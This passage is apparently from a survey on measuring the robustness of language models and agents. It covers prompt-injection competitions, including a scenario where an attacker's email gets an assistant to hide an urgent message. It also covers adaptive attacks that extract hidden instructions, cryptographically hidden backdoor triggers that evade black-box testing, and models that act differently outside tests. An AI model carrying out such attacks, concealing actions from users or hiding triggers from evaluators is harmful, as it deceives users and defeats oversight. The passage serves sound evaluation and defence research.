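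Evaluators also have no agreed attack to run. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) notes that image research has a standard strong attack, AutoAttack, but jailbreak research does not, and that a flawed attack inflates estimates of robustness. Two evaluators running different attacks could use the same number of queries on the same model and report very different success rates.

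HELM's 2022 judgement was reasonable for thirty models and the attacks of the time. It no longer holds for an evaluator with one system and a moderate budget, and even a thirty-model comparison could now include a limited search. But Liang and colleagues wanted to use the queries to approximate the worst case, and nobody yet knows how many that would take. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but they expect that running several independent searches per task would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini.

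If the newspaper took 200 toxic comments and allowed 800 rewrites of each, it would need at most 160,000 queries, which would cost $384 at the $2.40 per thousand that one image API charged in 2018. People would also have to check that each rewrite that got past the API was still toxic. Because the API returns only a label, the search would have less information to guide it than the search against AI agents. If the search found no rewrite that worked, the newspaper would know only that this search had failed.

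## What does human red teaming add, and why are its results hard to compare?

If an automated search finds no way past the classifier, the newspaper can still ask people to try. Human red teaming grew out of an older practice in which researchers had people write test questions that a current model would get wrong. In 2022, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its language models and try to get harmful answers, and DeepMind researchers used one language model to do the same to another. Automated attacks have improved a great deal since, but AI companies still pay people to attack their models.

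### How a competition works

The largest exercises are public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one on prompt injection that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held in late 2025. In it, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios.

The instructions for each scenario gave the user's request, the text that the attacker controlled, and the harm to cause. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who has written one of the emails, must get the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Participants worked on a web page that showed each model under a pseudonym, different for each person, so nobody could choose a target by reputation.

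Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt and could revise their text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. A program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the agent's reply hid the action from the user. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

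Other exercises differ at nearly every step. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that most instructions ask people only to write prompts, while some also ask them to judge the answers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition alongside their automated attacks, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool use, but didn't know whether it had a defence. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens submitted, and the shortest working attack on each challenge won $200. Human judges ruled on appeals when the automatic scoring seemed wrong.

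An earlier Gray Swan competition, in spring 2025, offered $171,800 in prizes, split between rewards for speed, number of successes and being first to break a model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every behaviour the organisers targeted.

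### What people find that a search misses

Nasr and colleagues report that people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks they used for comparison succeeded in none. Participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. (Their tables do show a success rate of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence. This may be rounding, since one success in 3,000 submissions would appear that way.)

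They also compared people with their automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. But the search had one run per scenario, while as many as several hundred people tried each one. If m people each have an independent chance p of succeeding, then

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

If 100 people each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, so a crowd can succeed in nearly every scenario even when most of its members fail. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One run of the search was therefore roughly as good as one determined participant, though participants, unlike the search, varied their effort between scenarios.

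The crowd has an advantage partly because its members start from different ideas, whereas an automated search tends to keep improving whatever worked first. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes automated attackers that often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed. Dozens of separate searches would share some of the crowd's advantage, but only if they didn't all start with the same few tricks.

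People can also work out an attack from the situation. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that human red-teamers use judgement to turn context into a strategy, whereas AI agents need detailed instructions about methods. Even choosing among known attacks takes skill. In the FAR.AI test, the combinations an expert chose worked on Grok 4.5 far more often than random ones. A regular on the newspaper's gaming forum might know insults that look harmless to outsiders and that no rewriting program would produce. They could also say whether a rewrite was still an insult.

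### Why a count of successes misleads

The 265 and 178 successes don't show that Spotlighting is the weaker defence. Participants attacked the two defences on different tasks, and a harder task would have produced fewer successes with any defence. The totals also depend on how many people took part and how long they kept going.

Those people chose to enter, so they are not a random sample, and their skills range from beginner to expert. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the newspaper invites 50 readers to get insults past its classifier. Forty-nine of them try 40 rewrites each and succeed 1% of the time, which gives about 20 successes in 1,960 attempts. The fiftieth finds a trick and submits 500 versions of it, of which 400 get through. That one reader raises the overall success rate from 1% to 17%. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate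 influence on their results.

Removing duplicates usually removes only identical text, so near-copies still count as separate successes. In the same competition, one person's template accounted for 63 successes with nearly identical wording, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Participants could also reuse attacks that had worked on other models. A model added late therefore faces attackers who already have working methods, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate against OpenAI's o3.

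Automated tools have the same problem. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports an experiment in which one attack tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then attacked both copies in new ways. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. Forty tasks is a small test, but the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the larger collection contained many rewordings of a few tricks.

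Prizes change what people work on. A prize for the number of successes makes easy targets attractive, while a prize for the first success draws people to models that nobody has broken. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, people who had already beaten a challenge could still gain by shortening their attack, so they had a reason to keep submitting.

This might explain some odd results in their tables. They ran each task with and without a defence, and the attack success rate was often higher with it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, the rate was 12.8% without the Protect AI filter and 32.5% with it. It is more plausible that the two versions attracted different people, or that people reused and polished attacks that had already worked, than that a filter for suspicious text made the agent so much more likely to follow attackers' instructions.

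### Successes, shares of attempts and expert hours

No single unit avoids all of these problems, but each supports some comparisons.

| Unit | What it supports | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of successes | A claim that the model can fail, with examples to study | Number of participants, repeated tricks, prizes |
| Share of attempts | Ranking models within one competition, if the scenarios and the attackers are similar | What counts as an attempt or a success, mix of skills |
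| Expert hours to first success | Comparing the effort needed to break two systems, if the goal and the experts' skill are the same | Luck, published weaknesses, choice of expert |

Dividing successes by attempts accounts for differences in effort, but only if everyone counts attempts the same way. In the late-2025 competition, the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The spring competition's results table gives an overall rate of 12.7%, yet 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is 3.4%. The table's stated denominator is user sessions, which may explain the gap. Comparing 12.7% in spring with 3.2% in late 2025 would suggest that agents had become four times as robust, when successes per attempt had barely changed. Even comparing 3.4% with 3.2% gives little evidence about progress, because the models and scenarios were different.

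Success rates are more informative within one competition. In late 2025, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. The models' ranking also stayed largely stable throughout the competition. Differences in how much effort attackers put into each model are very unlikely to explain a gap this large on their own.

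But the exact size of the gap depends on how success is defined. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining conditions, such as hiding the attack from the user, in about 53% of those. Opus met the remaining conditions in 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of all attempts. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus to concealed attacks, but only about 8 times as vulnerable if concealment isn't required.

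The attack success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report seem to understate what a skilled attacker could do, because they average over everyone's attempts, including those of beginners. People eventually beat Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless call the rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants had more information than a typical attacker would.

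Expert hours come closest to measuring how much work an attack takes, which is what a defender wants to know. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives this measure for two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, in this case one that worked across many requests about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

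To see how much of this could be luck, suppose that an expert working on either system has the same constant chance of success in each minute. The times T₁ and T₂ then follow the same exponential distribution, and the probability that the second is at least r times the first is

$$P(T_2 \ge rT_1)=\frac{1}{1+r}$$

A 42-fold increase would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but a fourfold increase would do so 20% of the time. A single search per system can therefore reveal only very large differences. Using several experts per system would reveal smaller differences but cost much more.

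The first search was also quick because the expert used a publicly known weakness, and the 10 minutes don't include the time someone had already spent finding it. For the second system, the expert had to develop a new attack. The comparison fairly reflects how long an attacker would have needed for each system at the time, but some of the difference arises because only the first weakness was public. If somebody published the second attack, the 7 hours could fall to 10 minutes. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

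The Institute also found much less progress for some developers, for requests outside biology, and for models with public weights, so the increase doesn't apply to AI systems in general. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

### Have AI attackers replaced people?

In July 2026, OpenAI published results for GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that, against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the late-2025 competition's scenarios, the AI attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The technical paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), also titled *GPT-Red*, adds that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target.

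In the original competition, people beat even the hardest model, Opus, in 35% of scenarios, so the 13% for GPT-5.1 is probably the average success rate of individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios in which anyone succeeded. If so, OpenAI compared an AI that could refine its attack with the average human attempt, rather than with the best attackers, who give a crowd its strength. GPT-Red also sometimes saw token probabilities, which is grey-box access, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI's largest runs of that kind. Wallace and colleagues say that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it didn't consider.

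Other evidence favours automation but is similarly hard to interpret. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who know how to automate an attack may be better attackers anyway, so automation may not explain the whole gap.

When someone has already set the goal and built the scenario, AI attackers probably do most of this work better and more cheaply than most people. GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Even there, people had given GPT-Red the goal, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on.

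An AI attacker also becomes a less independent test once developers train against it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded against that model in less than 4% of attempts in the competition scenarios. None of the stored human attacks from 2025 worked on GPT-5.6. Neither result shows what would happen if skilled people, or an AI it wasn't trained against, attacked GPT-5.6 and adapted to its answers.

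AI companies still pay for human red teaming. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored a competition in autumn 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but the company's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot.

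## What do observed failures, or their absence, say about the failure rate?

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in a hundred attempts, and the attempts are independent. By the formula used earlier for a crowd of red-teamers, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1% after one attempt, 60% after 90 and 98% after 400. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers to show that an attack success rate means little on its own. A paper could report any of the three for the same model and attack, depending on the number of attempts.

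Published comparisons have confused the chance that one attempt succeeds with the chance that at least one of many does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Huang's method drew 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful one, while GCG got a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time would nearly always count as a success for Huang's method and rarely for GCG.

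Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the smallest Llama 2 chat model 160 requests without any jailbreak, in their original wording. They tried each request 50 times at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreaks on this model, with about 50 attempts per request. The best reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but many of those jailbreaks may have been no better than repeating the original request 50 times.

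As with worst-of-k scores, the average success rate for one attempt doesn't determine the rate after many. An average of 1% could become about 60% after 90 attempts if every request has an independent 1% chance each time, or stay at 1% if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. In a milder case, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature left the average for one attempt near 20% at most settings, but gave more requests a small chance of success, which raised the rate after 49 attempts.

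The stopping rule can also bias the estimated failure rate. If an attacker retries each request until the first success, an evaluator might record 1/N for each request, where N is the number of attempts, and average the results. With a true rate of 1% per attempt, this average comes to 4.7%, because the few early successes raise it so much. Dividing total successes by total attempts avoids most of this bias.

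Even the ranking of two attacks can depend on these choices. On Vicuna, a small open model, Nguyen and colleagues found that rewriting a request succeeded on 64% of requests and a science-fiction template on 32%. Rewriting had up to 25 answers per request and the template had one. When both had at most five, the template scored 66% and rewriting 16%. (The second test also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.)

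Researchers who report a success rate should therefore state how many attempts each goal got, when the attempts stopped, who or what judged the answers, and how they combined the verdicts into one figure. Readers also need to see the requests. Of the ten requests about political activity in Chu's set, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids.

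### Judge error

Repeated attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, a model that never fails will show an attack success rate of about 60% after 90 attempts. A perfect judge would report the same rate for a model that fails 1% of the time.

For single attempts, let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

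$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured rate}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. On the first system, it recognises 76% of real successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge on each system separately.

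An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for α:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The judge in FAR.AI's jailbreak test counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those error rates, a measured success rate of 10% implies a true rate of about 10.4%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A measured rate of 2.3% implies a true rate of zero, because false positives alone would produce it.

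Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges. The first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The first three rows of the table are averages over three small open models, with 50 requests each.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model |
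|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack, 100 answers per request (Llama 2 only) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The first two judges ranked translation as the best of the eight attacks tested, while the third ranked it as the worst. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judges were wrong, but reading the answers suggests that the first two were. Of 50 Vicuna answers to translated requests that were read, 31 only translated the request back into English. In the test without an attack, an informal reading put the success rate at 42%, fairly close to the language model judge's 50%.

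A judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, ran safety classifiers repeatedly on each response and counted a jailbreak only if every verdict was "harmful". Going from one verdict to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's randomness switched off, the rates didn't change, but repeatable verdicts aren't necessarily correct. They conclude that a single verdict overstates success. Requiring ten out of ten, however, understates it, because a judge that recognises a real success 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time.

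### When nothing fails

If an evaluator makes n independent attempts and the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean result would have been less likely than one in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

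By the statistical rule of three, if the newspaper draws 300 threats at random from the forum and the classifier flags them all, the newspaper can be fairly confident that the classifier misses at most 1% of the forum's threats.

The attempts have to be independent, so dividing the same data more finely doesn't add evidence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, tested whether an evaluation system would accept a signal where there was none. It found no such errors in 20 independent components and reported an exact upper bound of 13.9% on the error rate. Dividing the same results more finely gave 0 errors in 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive only.

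If the judge detects only a share s of real failures, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3/(ns). With FAR.AI's judge, it would be 3.9/n.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report a much larger clean result. They work mostly at Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. They put three secrets in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had a second AI try to extract them. One defence, an output filter that blocks any answer containing pieces of those instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for two configurations, one with the filter alone and one with all the defences combined. But each had three runs of 5,000, so 15,000 is the number for each.) The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of

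$$\frac{3}{15{,}000} = 0.02\%$$

This bound holds only for attacks drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and these weren't. The attacker sent ten attacks per round, kept the five that scored best, and rewrote them for the next round. In one example from the study, a request for a script that compares configurations scored 0.10 on a leak scale from 0 to 1. The attacker rewrote it as a request for a script that checks whether secrets had been properly removed, which scored 0.95. A single rewrite can turn an attack that hardly works into one that works almost completely, so the success rate of earlier attacks is weak evidence of how well the next one will work.

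The study's other defences show how misleading the bound could be. The "sandwich" defence, which puts security rules at both ends of the instructions, went 276 rounds without a leak that scored 0.9 or more. After those 2,760 attacks, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.11% on the rate of such leaks. The defence broke in round 277. The sudden break doesn't prove by itself that adaptation caused it, because a fixed rate of about 1 in 2,770 would often produce the same pattern. The rewritten attacks are better evidence of adaptation, since they show individual prompts improving.

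Each run is one observation of whether such an attacker would eventually beat the filter. Three runs without a successful attack give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, on the chance that another run of 5,000 attacks would succeed, which is far higher than 0.02%.

The scoring also made it likely that the test would find no leaks. An answer counted as a leak only if it contained a secret, the chatbot's name or seven consecutive words of the instructions, and the filter was meant to block answers containing this kind of text. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The best argument for the filter, which Deep and colleagues make, is that ordinary program code checks the answer, and no prompt can make it stop checking. This would be a good reason to use a filter even after a much smaller test, but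 it doesn't show that the filter recognises every form a secret could take.

### Failures that a single answer misses

Even tiny failure rates matter for a popular model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) test new OpenAI models by having them continue real conversations with earlier models. They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper bound on the failure rate after 100,000 conversations without a failure. The paper warns that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

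An evaluator can look for such failures by testing more queries or by drawing more answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, generated without randomness, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so the single-answer test missed a difference between the two models that appeared with repeated sampling.

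With this many answers per request, even a judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would by mistake report at least one success on 63% of requests. Results for another model suggest that the judge used here was more accurate. It found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo 3 7B, so if it errs equally often on both models, its errors account for at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. But judges don't always err equally often on different models, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out.

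Wording made a large difference too. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For a question about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording that had the highest estimate. A sample of 10,000 answers is far too small to measure a rate of 1 in 8 million. Angell and colleagues made these estimates by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference, which requires the model's weights.

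### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They define the elicitation probability of a query x, p(x), as the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when every answer in a test is harmless, some queries have a higher p(x) than others, and the method extrapolates from the highest values.

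They first convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at the top end:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

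$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Because a is negative, the forecast rises with n. Converting the score back gives a probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁵ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 5 to 4, a factor of 0.8, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10⁻³·², or 0.06%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻²·⁵⁶, or 0.3%.

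Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had larger errors and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Across all their experiments, the forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests. Nobody has checked whether the forecasts hold for billions of queries.

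Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which requires token probabilities and therefore grey-box access. An evaluator with black-box access has to estimate p(x) by drawing many answers to each query. Jones and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 answers per query, or 500 where harmful answers were rare. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. The newspaper couldn't use this method because its classifier always gives the same label to the same comment. Every elicitation probability is therefore 0 or 1, and a test without failures contains no near misses.

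The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. Angell and colleagues repeated the forecasting with better probability estimates and found it reliable, but they had split one collection of reworded requests at random, so the first assumption was true by design. Each forecast uses ten queries, so a different test set could give a noticeably different line. The data also wouldn't show whether the most extreme queries behave in a fundamentally different way from the top ten.

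Another method needs only text outputs, provided that failures come in degrees. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long answers. Their method starts with a batch of random prompts and keeps those with the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer back below the current length, and repeats the process with a higher limit. If three rounds each keep the top tenth, and 20% of the final batch exceed the target length, the estimate is

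$$0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$$

Random sampling would need about 15,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Eshra and colleagues made some of their estimates with as few as 200 queries, and the models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts are strings of tokens that a formula generates from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

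### Triggers that tests rarely contain

All of these estimates depend on the test including inputs on which the model fails or nearly fails. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes how wrong an evaluator can be when the test lacks such inputs. It considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on a set of trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test inputs and a larger share δ of the inputs in real use. Each trigger causes an extra loss L, where loss is harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

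How many random test queries does it take to find a trigger? The chance of missing it m times is (1 − ε)ᵐ, so a 95% chance of including it at least once requires

$$m \approx \frac{\ln 20}{\varepsilon}$$

This is the rule of three solved for the number of queries. If the trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 test inputs, the evaluator needs about 300,000 queries, which would cost $720 at the 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand. Recognising the failure might be harder than paying for the queries. The 300,000 answers would contain about three real failures, but a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would also flag about 3,000 harmless answers.

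With far fewer queries, a passive evaluator, who only draws random test inputs, will probably see no trigger. The answers would then be the same whether the model was safe or not, so the evaluator has to give the same estimate in both cases. But the true risks differ by at least δL, so for at least one of the two models the estimate must be off by half of that or more. Srivastava's proof gives a somewhat weaker bound on the expected error:

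$$\text{error} \ge \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For example, suppose the classifier fails on a kind of gaming insult that appears in 1 in 100,000 news comments but 1 in 10 forum comments, and let L be 1. After testing on 10,000 random news comments, any estimate of the risk on the forum has an expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points for one of the two possible classifiers. Testing on random forum comments would quickly distinguish the two, because about one in ten would contain such an insult.

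An adaptive evaluator doesn't have to draw from the test distribution. To make adaptive queries useless, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A hash function, which turns each input into a number with no visible pattern, decides whether the input is a trigger. Earlier answers then say nothing about where the next trigger is, and m queries have a chance of at most mε of hitting one. The bound becomes

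$$\text{error} \ge \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

The formula no longer contains the large share δ. Triggers scattered without any pattern are, on average, as rare in real use as anywhere else. In the example above, the guaranteed error falls from 2.3 percentage points to about 2 in a million. The theorem shows that adaptive queries can't reliably find such triggers, but it doesn't show that an adaptive evaluator must overlook a large risk.

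Srivastava relies on cryptography to construct a large risk that no adaptive evaluator can find. A trapdoor one-way function f is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert without a secret key. The model receives pairs (x, π) and misbehaves only when f(π) = x. If x and π each have n bits, a random pair is a trigger with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for n = 128. Someone with the key can compute a matching π for any x, so every input in real use can be a trigger. No evaluator with realistic computing power could distinguish this model from a safe one except with negligible probability, however it chose its queries.

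The result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that nobody has proved, and on the evaluator being unable to compute f. An evaluator who could compute it would pick any π, calculate f(π) and have a trigger immediately. The function therefore has to be hidden inside the model. (Srivastava's separate result for white-box access doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in tests.)

### How far do the worst cases describe ordinary models?

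Srivastava says that he constructed the worst cases and that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models behave this way. There is good evidence that many of these models' failures aren't scattered as if by a hash function. If they were, rewriting a nearly successful attack would be no better than starting again. But the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues typically needed only tens of queries when it succeeded, and Deep's attacker improved its prompts by building on partial leaks. Inputs that make ordinary language models fail seem to be close to others that also cause failures, or nearly do, and a search can use those to find failures.

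These studies cover only failures that people found, so they would miss isolated failures with no near misses around them, whether or not such failures are common. Developers are unlikely to build a cryptographic trigger by accident, but someone who wanted to hide a backdoor would have good reason to build one. The computational result is therefore a more realistic concern for a model from an untrusted supplier.

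The passive bound doesn't require anything so exotic. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow and then driven where it snows all the time. The evaluator mainly has to think of testing the car in snow. A few dozen snowy drives may then reveal more than 300,000 drawn at random from the original data. This doesn't work if the failure is triggered by a condition that a test can't easily include, such as the absence of any sign that the model is being tested.

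## Does behaviour in a test carry over to real use?

Even if the evaluator has accounted for every condition that matters, the result may not carry over, because the move from test to deployment is itself a distribution shift. The system that customers use may differ from the one tested, and a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

### Changes behind the API

A provider can update a model, swap in a compressed copy, or add a filter or hidden system prompt without changing the model's name. The newspaper can catch many such changes by saving the API's answers to 300 random forum comments and resending the comments every week. Its classifier always gives the same comment the same label, so any changed answer means that the system has changed. If all 300 answers stay the same, then by the rule of three, an update has probably altered the answers to at most 1% of forum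 comments.

A chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the evaluator has to compare two distributions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. A function k measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which their text matches. If Y and Y′ are answers from the API, and Z and Z′ answers from the reference copy to the same prompt, the test estimates

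$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Z)$$

This measure compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets. With unlimited samples, it would be zero if both sets came from the same distribution. In a finite sample it is rarely exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how large it gets by chance. The evaluator can estimate this by shuffling each prompt's answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the measure each time. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the evaluator concludes that the systems differ. When they don't differ, the evaluator will wrongly reach this conclusion about 5% of the time.

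The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against a range of changes, including compression and further training. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. A 5% false alarm rate would explain only one or two of those.

Evaluators have no reference copy of a closed model, but they can compare the last day's answers with the first day's, or the endpoint reserved for evaluators with the public one. Finding no difference is only moderate evidence that the two are the same, because the test misses some changes and covers only the prompts used. A new filter that reacts to jailbreaks would leave answers to ordinary questions unchanged, so the prompts should include some of the attacks from the robustness test.

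The tool that scores a model's outputs can change too. Google's Perspective API scores how toxic a text is, and its developers retrain it often. The HELM benchmark had used it to score text written by language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same texts with a newer version of the API, and this alone changed the models' ranking. Anyone who compared a new model's score with HELM's published scores would have confused differences between the models with changes in the API.

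*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum record for evaluations: the endpoint and model version, the date of access, the sampling settings, any tools and surrounding software, the query budget, and the cases left out. The Perspective example is a good reason to add the full text of every answer and the judge's version. A later evaluator can then score the old and new models' answers with the same judge on the same day.

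### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

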